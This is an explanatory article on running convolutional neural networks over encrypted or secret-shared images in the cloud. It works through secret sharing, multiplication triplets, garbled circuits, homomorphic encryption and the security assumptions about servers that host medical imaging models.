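# Running convolutional neural networks on encrypted data in the cloud, and how a host could manipulate the model

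## Who sees the image, the model and the result when a convolutional neural network runs in the cloud?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model for images. It takes a grid of pixel values and returns scores, such as how likely an X-ray is to show a fracture. Running one for many users takes a lot of computing, so organisations that train CNNs often rent servers to run them and let clients send images over the internet. Outsourced prediction means running a trained model for clients on servers that the model owner does not control. Cryptographers have built several ways to do this without the servers reading the images. Most of these methods assume that the servers carry out the agreed computation, and they guarantee the client much less if the servers do something else.

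Hospitals in England already send scans to outside software. In NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot*, hospital trusts in the East Midlands and the Thames Valley submit X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans to a central platform provided by the company Cimar. The platform forwards each scan to a commercial AI product that suits the disease, body part and scan type, and the product returns a marked-up image. During an initial test phase, no results go back to the trusts for clinical decisions. Radiologists can start using the results if the products perform well enough. Before upload, each trust replaces names and other direct identifiers with pseudonyms that only the trust can reverse. The platform initially keeps images for no more than 30 days.

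Pseudonyms hide whose scan it is, but the AI product still works on the actual pixels, and whoever operates the machines it runs on can read them too.

The hospital trust (the client) has the image, the AI vendor (the model owner) owns the model, and the host runs the model on its servers. A vendor that runs its product on its own machines is both owner and host, but these are often different parties. The UK government's *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening* (2025) describes a single NHS cloud, due for research use in 2027, that will hold several AI screening tools and connect to every trust. The operator of such a cloud is the host, and can copy a vendor's model unless the vendor encrypts it.

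### What the network computes

*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Convolutional Neural Network Predictions* (Li, Chow and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical CNN as having four types of layer: convolution, activation, pooling and fully connected. A toy network with a 3×3 image and two 2×2 kernels (grids of weights) is enough to show all four.

```
image        kernel A     kernel B
3 1 0         1 -1        -1  0
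2 1 4         0  1         0  1
0 3 1
```

The convolutional layer slides each kernel over the image. At every position it multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds up the products. Kernel A on the top-left corner gives 3×1 + 1×(−1) + 2×0 + 1×1 = 3, and the other three positions give 5, 4 and −2. Kernel B gives −2, 3, 1 and 0.

The activation layer then applies a function to each number separately, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, kernel A's output becomes 3, 5, 4, 0 and kernel B's becomes 0, 3, 1, 0. The pooling layer shrinks each grid. Average pooling takes the mean, which is 3 for kernel A and 1 for kernel B. Max pooling would take the largest value instead, 5 and 3.

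Finally, the fully connected layer computes one weighted sum per possible answer. Suppose "fracture" has the weights 2 and −1, and "no fracture" has −1 and 4. The scores are 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 and −1×3 + 4×1 = 1, so the network outputs "fracture". Training sets the kernels and the weights, which a model owner wants to keep secret. Real networks are far larger. The one that Li and colleagues run on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs, has 17 layers and uses 64 kernels in most of its convolutions.

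The most important property of a layer for cryptography is linearity. A layer is linear if its input can be split into two parts that add up to it, the layer applied to each part, and the two outputs added to get the right answer. Convolution, average pooling and the fully connected layer are linear. ReLU is not. If −2 is split into 5 and −7, ReLU gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5 instead of 0. Max pooling is not linear either. If the pair (3, 5) is split into (1, 4) and (2, 1), the two maxima are 4 and 2, which add up to 6 instead of 5.

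Every scheme for private prediction has to deal with this split between linear and nonlinear operations. In the CIFAR-10 network of Li and colleagues, the first convolution takes 0.425 seconds and the ReLU after it takes 20.304 seconds. The next convolution, which is also linear but has many more input channels, takes 9.062 seconds. They also replace max pooling with average pooling because it is linear. This lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point, from 74% to 73%, which they consider acceptable for most uses but possibly too much for diagnosing disease.

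### Three ways to compute on hidden numbers

Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking parts that reveal it only in combination. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, give an example in arithmetic modulo 256, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 255. To share the secret 5, its owner gives one server a random number, 201, and the other server 60, since 201 + 60 = 261, which wraps round to 5. To calculate 3x + 2, where x is the secret, one server computes 3×201 + 2, which wraps round to 93, and the other computes 3×60 = 180. The two results add up to 273, which wraps round to 17, the right answer. The servers exchange no messages during this calculation.

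ReLU is harder because a server cannot determine from its own share whether to set the value to zero. A server that holds 201 would hold the same 201 if the secret were −5 and the other share were 50, so it needs information from the other server. Multiplying two shared values also requires the servers to exchange messages. They prepare for it with a multiplication triplet, which consists of shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product ab. Convolution therefore takes more work when the model is secret as well as the image, because each product then has two secret factors.

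With homomorphic encryption (HE), the client encrypts the image, the host does arithmetic on the ciphertexts, and only the client can decrypt the result. Mann, Weinert and colleagues explain in *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference* that schemes supporting only addition or only multiplication are not too difficult to create, but the first to support both without limit, known as fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), was Gentry's in 2009. Ciphertexts in these schemes carry a little random noise, which grows with every operation and eventually makes decryption fail. A slow procedure called bootstrapping resets the noise, but a designer who knows the computation in advance can avoid it by choosing parameters that keep the noise within bounds. Additions and multiplications can compute only polynomials, so they cannot compute ReLU exactly. One workaround, covered in *SoK* (2025), a survey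 of FHE for AI, is to train the network with a substitute such as squaring, though this generally suits only smaller networks.

Garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s, let two parties compute a function without showing each other their inputs. The parties write the function as a circuit of AND and XOR gates. One of them, the garbler, encrypts the circuit, and the other, the evaluator, works through it gate by gate on encrypted inputs. The evaluator gets its own inputs in encrypted form through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the receiver gets one of the sender's items without seeing the others, and the sender does not learn which one the receiver picked. Comparisons are straightforward in garbled circuits, so Li and colleagues use them for ReLU and use secret sharing for everything else.

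### Who sees what

Without cryptography, the host can read the image, the model and the result. Once the client encrypts or secret-shares the image, schemes differ mainly in who can read the model.

| Arrangement | Who sees the image | Who sees the model's weights | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host owns the model and runs it in clear | Client | Host, as owner | Client |
| The host runs another party's model in clear | Client | Owner and host | Client |
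| The owner encrypts or secret-shares the model before handing it over | Client | Owner | Client |

Researchers have most often studied the case where the host also owns the model. In *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023), the client supplies an image and receives a label, while the server supplies the model and receives nothing. Both sides know the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers), so the weights are the only secret part of the model. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021) tested this approach by running a chest X-ray model on 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India, once normally and once under a cryptographic protocol between model vendor and data owner. It found no significant difference for any diagnosis in AUROC, a measure of how well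 the scores separate sick patients from healthy ones. This is decent evidence that this kind of privacy need not reduce accuracy, at least for that model, but it does not show whether a commercial vendor would run the model it had promised.

If the host is a third party, the same cryptography still protects the client, but the owner is at risk if the host can read the model. According to Li and colleagues, such a host could pirate the model, sell predictions from it, or test whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Knowing the weights also makes it easier to craft adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool the model.

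*Secure Prediction of Neural Network in the Cloud* (2020), a survey, defines secure outsourcing as hiding the model from its own host, whereas two-party protocols protect the client and the model owner only from each other. Of the nine earlier schemes that Li and colleagues compare, six leave the model readable to the server. Of the other three, SecureML divides the model between two servers as secret shares, as Li and colleagues also do. CryptoDL and E2DM encrypt the model homomorphically with the client's key, so each client needs a fresh encrypted copy, and a client who obtains its copy can decrypt the model. With either method, the servers still need to know the layer structure to run the model.

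### What the guarantees assume

All of these entries depend on how the host behaves. Cryptographers distinguish a semi-honest party, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, from a malicious party, which may depart from the protocol in any way. In *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on security proofs, Lindell (2017) calls the semi-honest model very weak, since a party may be able to break a protocol completely just by choosing its random numbers non-randomly. He thinks the model can suffice where the parties essentially trust each other and only want no record of their inputs left elsewhere. Pentyala and colleagues (2026) still adopt the semi-honest model as standard in the field, and note that protection against malicious parties needs additional checks, which add overhead.

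Schemes with two servers also assume non-collusion, meaning that the servers do not pool what they hold. If the operators of the two servers above combine 201 and 60, they recover the 5, and the client might never find out. Li and colleagues argue that most providers care too much about their reputation to risk it. This argument is commercial rather than cryptographic, and it seems weak if one company runs both servers. Pentyala and colleagues suggest that the servers be run by two independent cloud providers, or by the model owner and an independent organisation. Their protocol also needs a trusted dealer, who prepares the random numbers and must not collude with either server.

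Under these assumptions, papers usually prove privacy by simulation, which means showing that a party could have made up everything it saw during the protocol using only its own input and output. For the server that received 201, a simulator without access to the secret can draw a random number between 0 and 255 instead. A real share is also uniformly random, so no test can tell the two apart, and the server learned nothing from its share. Li and colleagues do this for each layer. For the convolution, their simulator makes up the triplet and the other server's messages, then computes the output share with the protocol's own formula. The result is indistinguishable from a real run.

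The proof covers only what a party learns beyond its own output, so anything the output itself reveals, for instance about the model, does not count as a leak. The semi-honest version of the proof assumes that every party follows the protocol, so it does not protect against a server that returns a wrong answer.

Privacy means that nobody learns more than they should, while integrity means that the result is what the agreed model gives on the client's input. A scheme can provide privacy without integrity. If the server that holds 180 in the example above sends back 181, the client adds up the shares and gets 18 instead of 17, with no sign of the error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme "fails to provide verifiability" because the servers can deviate and return wrong results.

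Proofs of security against malicious parties do cover correct results. They show that an attacker can do no more harm in the real protocol than in an imaginary one, where an incorruptible third party collects the inputs, does the computation and hands out the results. But even in the imaginary protocol, Lindell explains, a corrupt party can send in a different input from the one it was supposed to use, and the definition judges correctness by the input it actually sent. When the host supplies the model, the model is its input. In *Fusion* (2022), a protocol for cases such as medical diagnosis, the threat is a server that runs a low-quality model and wants the client to believe that the answers come from a good one. A protocol that is secure against malicious parties in the standard sense does not rule that out unless something also ties the host to one particular model.

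## How can two servers run a CNN when neither sees the image or the model?

The design goes back to 2017, when Mohassel and Zhang's *SecureML* proposed that data owners split their records into random shares and give them to two servers that do not collude. The servers use multiplication triplets to multiply shared numbers and garbled circuits to compare them. The main purpose was to train models on the combined data of several owners. Prediction needed little extra work, since it is the forward half of a training step, but *SecureML* covered only regressions and simple fully connected networks. Li and colleagues extended the design to CNNs in a 2020 preprint, which became a journal article in 2022. In their scheme, neither server learns the image, the weights, any intermediate value or the result, as long as both follow the protocol and do not pool their shares.

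### Setting up

The model owner splits every kernel weight and every fully connected weight into two random shares, sends one share to each server, and can then go offline. The same two sets of shares serve every client. A client splits each pixel of its image in the same way, sends one share to each server, and waits for each to return a share of the answer. Li and colleagues measured the client's work, splitting the image and adding the two shares of the answer, at about 6 microseconds for a small greyscale image and 22 microseconds for a CIFAR-10 photograph. In several earlier schemes, such as MiniONN, the client must stay online and compute along with the server.

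The two servers compute every layer on shares. They start each layer with shares of its input and finish with shares of its output, so the layers can follow one another in any order.

### Multiplying a hidden pixel by a hidden weight

For the additions in a convolution, each server can add up its own shares. But to multiply a pixel G by a weight C, the servers need (G1 + G2) × (C1 + C2), where 1 and 2 mark the two servers' shares. The expanded product includes G1×C2 and G2×C1, and neither server holds both factors of either term.

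The servers get round this with a triplet that they prepared earlier, in which A and B are the random numbers and Z is their product. Each server has only its own shares of the three. They use A to mask the pixel and B to mask the weight, and then reveal only the masked values U = G − A and V = C − B to each other. After that, each server can compute its share of the product alone:

```
Server 1:  H1 = −U·V + G1·V + C1·U + Z1
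Server 2:  H2 =        G2·V + C2·U + Z2
```

Here is an example in arithmetic modulo 64, with a pixel of 7 and a weight of 3.

| | Real value | Server 1's share | Server 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel G | 7 | 50 | 21 |
| Weight C | 3 | 10 | 57 |
| Mask A | 5 | 40 | 29 |
| Mask B | 2 | 33 | 33 |
| Z = A×B | 10 | 30 | 44 |
| U = G − A | 2 | 10 | 56 |
| V = C − B | 1 | 41 | 24 |
| Result H | 21 | 34 | 51 |

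Each server subtracts its share of A from its share of G. Server 1 gets 50 − 40 = 10, and server 2 gets 21 − 29 = −8, which wraps round to 56. They exchange these numbers and add them, so both know that U is 2. In the same way, they learn that V is 1. They learn nothing about the pixel from this, because A is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 63. A pixel of 40 with a mask of 38 would also have given 2.

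Server 1 then computes −2×1 + 50×1 + 10×2 + 30 = 98, which wraps round to 34. Server 2 computes 21×1 + 57×2 + 44 = 179, which wraps round to 51. Adding the two results would give 85, which wraps round to 21, or 7×3, but nobody adds them at this stage.

Adding the two formulas shows why this always works. The shares combine to give −UV + GV + CU + AB. Since G = U + A and C = V + B, this equals UV + AV + BU + AB, which is (U + A) × (V + B), or G×C. Only server 1 subtracts UV because it must be subtracted just once.

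For a real convolution, G is a list of the pixels in a patch of the image and C is a list of the kernel's weights. The servers multiply each pixel-weight pair in the same way, and each adds up its own shares of the products. They can send all of a layer's masked values together, so a convolution needs only one exchange of messages, however many products it contains.

Li and colleagues tested a nine-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network's first layer slides 16 kernels of 5×5 weights over 576 positions, which takes 230,400 multiplications. If each multiplication used its own triplet, each server would send 460,800 masked numbers. Mohassel and Zhang had already found a way to reduce this number by using triplets of random matrices, so that each entry gets one mask no matter how many products it enters. The layer multiplies a 16×25 matrix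 of weights by a 25×576 matrix of pixels, so with their method each server would send only 400 + 14,400 = 14,800 masked numbers.

Reusing a mask is safe here because it always covers the same number. But if two images shared a mask, the servers would see G − A for the first and G′ − A for the second, and could subtract one from the other to learn exactly how the images differ. Every image therefore needs fresh masks for its pixels.

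### Making the triplets

The servers prepare the triplets in an offline phase, before the image arrives. They need shares of A×B, but neither server is allowed to know A or B. Li and colleagues solve this problem with homomorphic encryption, which their scheme uses only for this step.

In the example, server 1 has picked the random shares 40 and 33, and server 2 has picked 29 and 33. Each can multiply its own two numbers. The two cross products, server 1's 40 times server 2's 33 and server 2's 29 times server 1's 33, take some cooperation:

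1. Server 1 encrypts its 40 and its 33 with its own public key and sends both ciphertexts to server 2.
2. Server 2 multiplies the encrypted 40 by its own 33 and the encrypted 33 by its own 29. It adds the two results and a random number, say 17, all under encryption, and sends back the sum.
3. Server 1 decrypts 40×33 + 29×33 + 17 = 2,294, which wraps round to 54. It adds its own product, 40×33, and gets 30 as its share of Z.
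4. Server 2 takes its own product, 29×33, subtracts the 17, and gets 44.

The shares 30 and 44 add up to 74, which wraps round to 10, the correct result. The 17 protects server 2's two secret numbers. Without it, server 1 would decrypt a sum in which those numbers were the only unknowns, and could work out which pairs were possible.

This only requires multiplying a ciphertext by a known number and adding ciphertexts, so the noise stays small and the servers never need the slow bootstrapping step. The encryption still takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues use packing to spread that work over many numbers. Their encryption scheme can hold 4,096 numbers in one ciphertext, and one operation on the ciphertext acts on all of them. The triplets in their test took 79.7 seconds without packing and 19.6 milliseconds with it. That is about 4,060 times faster, close to the 4,096-fold speedup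 expected from packing alone. MiniONN had already packed its triplets the same way.

They also stopped the servers from waiting for each other. Server 2 can encrypt its random numbers and compute its own products while server 1's ciphertexts are still on their way, which cut the time to 17.0 milliseconds. In the online phase, the servers similarly compute on one image while transmitting the masked values of another.

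Mohassel and Zhang compared two ways to make triplets, one based on homomorphic encryption and the other on oblivious transfer. The oblivious transfer method sends much more data but runs faster when the servers are close together. Over a slow connection between the two coasts of the United States, it became much slower, while the homomorphic method took almost the same time as before. This matters for outsourced prediction because two independent operators may well have their machines in different places.

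Mohassel and Zhang also tried letting the clients make the triplets. A client can do this without heavy cryptography by picking A and B, multiplying them and sharing out the result. But the client then knows the masks. Both servers see V = C − B, so a client that knows B needs only one cooperative server to recover the weight C, which in the example is 1 + 2 = 3. They therefore allow this variant only on the added assumption that no client colludes with a server, which seems a strong assumption when the model is valuable and anyone can sign up as a client.

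### ReLU, pooling and the final scores

After the convolution, server 1 holds 34 and server 2 holds 51. For ReLU they need to find out whether the sum is positive without either of them learning the answer, and they use a garbled circuit for it. Server 1 puts in 34. Server 2 puts in 51 and a fresh random number R, say 45. The circuit that Li and colleagues designed has four parts:

- an adder, which combines the shares into 21;
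- a comparison, which checks whether 21 is greater than 0 (modulo 64, the numbers from 32 to 63 stand for negative values);
- a selector, which outputs 21 if it is and 0 otherwise;
- a subtraction, which takes away R.

Server 1 receives 21 − 45 = −24, which wraps round to 40. Server 2 keeps 45 as its share. The two shares add up to 85, which wraps round to 21, the right output. If the convolution had produced −2 instead, the selector would have output 0 and server 1 would have received 0 − 45 = −45, which wraps round to 19. Both 40 and 19 look random to server 1 because it does not know R.

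This computes ReLU exactly. Earlier schemes based on homomorphic encryption replaced ReLU with a polynomial, which approximates it well only near zero. Li and colleagues plotted polynomials of various degrees against ReLU and found the fit satisfactory for inputs smaller than 4 in absolute value and very poor for larger ones. Mohassel and Zhang had found a similar problem in training. When they replaced the logistic function in a logistic regression on MNIST with a polynomial of degree 2, accuracy fell from 98.64% to 42.17%, and they needed a polynomial of degree 10 to restore it.

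Mohassel and Zhang use a smaller circuit, which adds the shares and outputs only the sign of the sum, still in shared form. The servers then use oblivious transfer to multiply the hidden sign by the hidden value. Much recent work also splits ReLU into a sign test and a multiplication. Pentyala and colleagues, for instance, multiply the secret input by a secret bit that is 0 if the input is negative and 1 otherwise.

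Average pooling comes next, and each server can do it alone by averaging its own shares. Li and colleagues write this as ordinary division, but that can give the wrong average when the shares wrap round. In the toy network from the first section, pooling turns 3, 5, 4 and 0 into 3. The four numbers add up to 12, which the servers might hold as 50 and 26. Dividing each share by 4 and dropping the remainder gives 12 and 6, which add up to 18 instead of 3.

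Mohassel and Zhang's rule fixes this. Server 1 divides normally and gets 12. Server 2 subtracts its share from 64 to get 38, divides by 4 to get 9, and subtracts that from 64 to get 55. The two results add up to 67, which wraps round to 3. The rule can be off by one in the last digit, and it fails completely if the original shares add up to the value without wrapping round. That would happen about one time in five with numbers this small, but at most about one time in two billion with 64-bit shares and values below 2³².

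They needed the rule because the servers store weights, which are usually fractions, as whole numbers scaled up by a fixed factor. Every multiplication multiplies that factor in again, so the servers have to cut it back each time or the numbers soon become too large. Before *SecureML*, researchers often did the cutting inside a garbled circuit, which was very slow. In tests on MNIST and one other dataset, Mohassel and Zhang found that the rule's small rounding errors did not affect accuracy.

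The servers compute the fully connected layer with triplets, the same way they compute the convolution. Each server then sends the client its share of every score. The client adds the two shares of each score and picks the answer with the highest score. Because the client sees all the scores, it could use the results of many queries to learn something about the model.

### What it cost in 2020

Li and colleagues ran the client and the two servers on separate machines, each with a four-core 1.6 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory, without using a graphics processor (GPU). One MNIST digit took 3.8 seconds, and one CIFAR-10 photograph took 76.2 seconds. When the servers didn't wait for each other's messages, these times fell slightly, to 3.7 and 73.4 seconds. On CIFAR-10, the ReLU layers took 53.6 seconds and the convolutions took 14.7. Most of the rest was offline preparation.

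At least one copy of the paper has a wrong MNIST number in its timing table. It lists 0.425 seconds for the first ReLU layer, which makes the layers add up to only 1.4 seconds instead of 3.8. Li and colleagues measured ReLU at 0.310 milliseconds per value in the online phase, so the layer's 9,216 values should take about 2.86 seconds, which fits the total almost exactly. The 0.425 is probably a copying error, since the first CIFAR-10 convolution, one column over, has the same time.

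Switching to average pooling cost even less accuracy on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The network reached 99.0%, against 99.1% with max pooling.

Li and colleagues also compared their speed with that of three earlier systems:

| Compared with | Does that system hide the model from its host? | Test | Speed-up | Reduction in data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureML | Yes | One MNIST network | 122× | 1.09× |
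| MiniONN | No | Average of four MNIST networks | 14.63× | 36.69× |
| EzPC | No | Average of four MNIST networks | 8.19× | 31.32× |
| MiniONN | No | CIFAR-10 | 7.14× | 13.88× |
| EzPC | No | CIFAR-10 | 3.48× | 77.46× |

The 122× figure comes from a single network with three fully connected layers and squaring in place of ReLU. It is weak evidence about CNNs because that network contains no convolution and no garbled circuit.

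The offline time for that network also looks too short. The network needs 784×128 + 128×128 + 128×10 = 118,016 multiplications. At one triplet each, that makes 29 batches of 4,096, which would take about half a second at 17 milliseconds per batch. Li and colleagues report an offline phase of 7 milliseconds or less, shorter than a single batch. They may have saved work in a way they do not describe, or the timing may leave out most of the triplet generation, in which case the speed-up over SecureML would be less than tenfold.

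The comparison with polynomial approximations is doubtful for a similar reason. They report that their ReLU circuit is up to 265 times faster than a degree-6 polynomial. The circuit's time of 0.310 milliseconds is an average over a batch of 4,096 values, but they do not say whether the polynomial's 82 milliseconds cover one value or a whole batch. The circuit takes about 1.3 seconds for a whole batch, so if the polynomial's time is also for a batch, the polynomial is faster.

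In 2020, two ordinary machines could run a small CNN on a hidden image with a hidden model in about a minute, as accurately as the unencrypted network. ReLU was clearly the bottleneck.

### What the proof takes for granted

The privacy proofs of Li and colleagues assume semi-honest servers that do not collude. In Mohassel and Zhang's version of this assumption, an attacker can control any number of clients and at most one server, and every party it controls still follows the protocol.

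Neither proof covers a server that deviates from the protocol. Every message in the online phase looks like a random number, so server 2 cannot tell whether the value it received from server 1 is the one the protocol prescribes. To add verifiability, Li and colleagues suggest using protocols that are secure against malicious parties, with more than two non-colluding servers.

### Three servers, GPUs and larger images

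The 2020 timings are now mostly of historical interest. *PIGEON* (Harth-Kitzerow, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field got from SecureML to systems that handle full-sized photographs. One step was to add a third server. If at most one of the three is corrupt, the preparation takes much less work than in two-server protocols. The ABY3 system introduced efficient ways to switch between shared numbers and shared bits in this setting, and many other systems built on it.

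CryptGPU then moved the servers' calculations to GPUs, which made predictions with large networks two to eight times faster. Piranha was about four times faster than CryptGPU, and a 2023 survey of 53 systems found it was the fastest.

Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues found that the GPU was slowing down part of the work. GPUs are very good at the large matrix multiplications in a convolution, but in a secret-shared ReLU the servers work on individual bits and exchange messages many times. Each time, the data must travel from the GPU to the main processor and back. Piranha's four-server version used less than 2% of the available network capacity during ReLU.

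Their own system runs ReLU on the main processor, packing the bits of many values into one long register so that a single instruction handles all of them. It uses the GPU only for convolutions and fully connected layers. They tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs much larger than those in CIFAR-10, with two widely used CNNs and batches of 192 images:

| Three servers, ImageNet | ResNet50 (images per second) | VGG16 (images per second) |
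|---|---|---|
| Piranha | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| PIGEON, main processor only | 8.37 | 4.76 |
| PIGEON, convolutions on the GPU | 7.88 | 7.65 |
| No privacy, one machine | 499 | 392 |

These figures include the preparation phase. Private prediction was still 50 to 60 times slower than ordinary prediction and needed three machines instead of one. Like Li and colleagues, they replaced max pooling with average pooling, which they describe as common practice.

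Changing how the servers find the sign of a number made the system somewhat faster. To find the sign, the servers have to add up the shares bit by bit. One kind of adder needs fewer rounds of messages than another but sends more data. With large batches the amount of data matters more than the number of rounds, and switching to the adder that sends less data raised ResNet50 to 12.7 images per second. Looking at only 8 of the 32 bits raised VGG16 on the GPU to about 12.5 images per second, but this sometimes gets a ReLU wrong.

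The 2025 figures are hard to compare directly with the 76 seconds of 2020 because the networks and machines are different. They also measure throughput. At 7.65 images per second, a batch of 192 takes 25 seconds, and someone who sends a single scan must wait that long for an answer. Still, a version of VGG16 processed a batch of 192 CIFAR-10 photographs, the kind of image Li and colleagues used, in under a second.

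ReLU is still the main bottleneck, mainly because of the data the servers must exchange to compute it. To run VGG16 on a batch of 192 images, each server sends about 56 GB, 45 GB of it for the activation layers. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues used more than 70% of their network bandwidth by the end, and conclude that little more can be gained without better protocols.

Function secret sharing, a different approach, has produced even faster results. The servers hold shares of a function rather than only of numbers, which makes comparisons much faster once the image has arrived. But the published timings usually leave out the preparation, which is resource-intensive, and are measured as if a trusted dealer had already delivered the material to each server's disk or memory. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues cite work by Garimella and others showing that a busy service may have to wait for the preparation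 to finish before it can start on the next request.

Some recent designs also save time by not hiding the model. Pentyala and colleagues treat the weights as public in their two-server system for predicting how drugs bind to proteins. The servers then need no triplets for convolutions and communicate only for the nonlinear layers. This suits an owner whose weights are already public, but the AI vendors in the first section would probably not accept it.

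Work in 2026 still assumes semi-honest servers. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026), for example, extends private prediction beyond the four servers that most protocols support, provided that a majority are honest. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues do include a four-server protocol that is secure against a malicious server and was only about 20% slower on VGG16 than their semi-honest three-server version, but it assumes that at most one server is corrupt.

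Adding a third server does not make collusion less of a problem. The three-server system tolerates only one corrupt server, so any two that pool their shares can recover the image and the model. Three pairs of servers could collude this way, compared with one pair in a two-server system.

The operators also have to be independent, yet their servers need a very fast connection. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues consider it unrealistic to put all the servers in one data centre, but they tested on a local network with 25 gigabits per second and a round trip of 0.3 milliseconds. To run VGG16 on one ImageNet photograph, each server must send roughly 290 MB. Over the coast-to-coast link that Mohassel and Zhang measured in 2017, at 9 MB per second, that would take about half a minute per image, not counting the link's 72 milliseconds of delay.

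## How can a single server run a CNN on encrypted images?

Two-server schemes lose their privacy if the operators pool their shares. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) avoids this risk by using a single server, the host, which runs the whole network on ciphertexts. This takes far more computation than a two-server scheme. In most FHE schemes the host also sees the model's weights unencrypted, which suits a host that owns the model.

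Xie, Bilenko and colleagues (2014), in *Crypto-Nets*, were probably the first to apply this idea to neural networks. In their example, a hospital wants a cloud service to predict whether a patient will be readmitted, but is not allowed to reveal the patient's file. A host can compute only polynomials on ciphertexts, but Xie and colleagues pointed out that ReLU, max pooling and the other common layers are continuous functions. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes if the inputs stay within fixed bounds. So for any CNN, a host could compute some polynomial on ciphertexts that gives almost the same answers.

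If a polynomial of degree d replaces the activation in each of l layers, the whole network computes a polynomial of degree d^l. With squaring, the degree is 4 after two layers and more than a million after twenty. A higher degree needs larger ciphertexts and more time, so Xie and colleagues suggested training a shallow, wide network to imitate the deep one. CryptoNets followed in 2016 and took 250 seconds to run a small CNN once, according to *HTCNN* (Ye, Huang and colleagues), which describes a later system.

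### Arithmetic on a ciphertext

A simplified version of the encryption shows why the host needs no key. The client picks a secret key, say 5. To encrypt the pixel 7 modulo 64, it draws a random number, say 9, and computes 7 − 9×5 = −38, which wraps round to 26. The ciphertext is the pair (26, 9). To decrypt it, the client computes 26 + 9×5 = 71, which wraps round to 7.

The host knows the weight 3. It multiplies both halves of the ciphertext by 3 and gets (78, 27), which wraps round to (14, 27). The client decrypts this as 14 + 27×5 = 149, which wraps round to 21, or 7×3. The host could just as easily have multiplied by 4, a problem the next section covers. Adding two ciphertexts half by half adds the pixels inside them, so the host can compute any weighted sum.

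To square a pixel, the host multiplies its ciphertext by itself. The result has three parts instead of two, and the client would have to multiply the third by the square of its key to decrypt it. The host reduces the result to two parts using an evaluation key, an encrypted form of the squared key that the client supplies in advance.

Anyone who knows one pixel and its ciphertext can work out the key in the toy scheme. Real schemes prevent this by adding a small random error to each ciphertext and using polynomials with thousands of coefficients in place of single numbers. Most recent work on encrypted CNNs uses a scheme called CKKS, after its inventors' initials. CKKS multiplies fractions by a large factor, stores them as whole numbers, and treats the random error as a rounding error.

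### Packing and rotating

A CKKS ciphertext usually has 32,768 slots, each able to hold one number. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32×32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, which fill less than a tenth of the slots. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224×224 pixels has 150,528 numbers and needs five ciphertexts.

Each operation acts on every slot at once. The host can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, or rotate the slots, which shifts every value by the same number of places. It cannot pick out a single slot efficiently. A convolution has to combine neighbouring pixels, so the host rotates the slots until those pixels line up.

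Here is the toy image from the first section, packed row by row, with kernel A (1, −1, 0, 1). In the packed image, a pixel's right-hand neighbour is one place along, and the pixel diagonally below it is four places along.

```
packed image                3   1   0   2   1   4   0   3   1
rotated by 1                1   0   2   1   4   0   3   1   3
rotated by 4                1   4   0   3   1   3   1   0   2
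first - second + third      3   5  -2   4  -2   7  -2   2   0
keep complete windows       3   5   0   4  -2   0   0   0   0
```

The last row contains 3, 5, 4 and −2, the same results as in the first section. The other five slots belong to positions where the kernel extends past the edge of the image. The host could set them to zero by multiplying by a row of ones and zeros, but every multiplication uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity. Ye and colleagues put the zeros into the weights beforehand, so that a single multiplication applies the weights and clears the extra slots.

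Rotation is slow. *FEnc²* (Ran, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of operation takes 4.8 milliseconds on a GPU, compared with 0.15 milliseconds for an addition or a multiplication by an unencrypted weight. A rotated ciphertext no longer decrypts with the client's key, so the host has to convert it back with another evaluation key, which can take up 60 MiB. For single ImageNet photographs, Ran and colleagues found that rotations took about 70% of an earlier system's running time.

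A trick called baby-step giant-step reduces the number of rotations. Suppose a layer needs 16 copies of the image, rotated by 0 to 15 places, each multiplied by its own weights. Computing this directly takes 15 rotations. Instead, the host can rotate the image by 1, 2 and 3 places and form four partial sums from the original and these copies. It then rotates three of the sums by 4, 8 and 12 places and adds all four together, for a total of six rotations. The weights have to be shifted the other way to compensate, but they are unencrypted, so the host can do this in advance with very little computation.

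*Orion* (Ebel, Garimella and Reagen, 2023) uses this trick in every convolution and fully connected layer. Its software translates an ordinary CNN, written with the PyTorch library, into operations on ciphertexts. ResNet-20, a 20-layer CNN that most papers use as their test case, needs 836 rotations for one CIFAR-10 photograph, while ResNet-50 needs 143,217 for one ImageNet photograph.

CryptoNets avoided rotations by putting the pixels at the same position in many images into one ciphertext. A 28×28 image therefore needs 784 ciphertexts. Neighbouring pixels are in different ciphertexts, so the host can combine them by addition. This fills every slot if the client has thousands of images to classify, but a client with only one image waits just as long. LoLa, a later system, put a single image in each ciphertext, which shortened the wait but used only about 20% of the slots.

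Ye and colleagues used an intermediate approach for clients with a moderate number of images, grouping the pixels that are multiplied by the same kernel weight and filling the remaining slots with other images. On one CPU thread, their system classified 163 MNIST digits in 10.4 seconds, or about 0.06 seconds per digit, with 98.95% accuracy.

### Levels and bootstrapping

CKKS typically multiplies numbers by a scaling factor of about a trillion. The host has to divide this factor out again after every multiplication, as the servers do in secret sharing. In CKKS, this division also shrinks the modulus, the number at which the ciphertext's arithmetic wraps round. Cryptographers measure how much of the modulus is left in levels. Each multiplication uses up one level, and at level 0 the host can't multiply any more.

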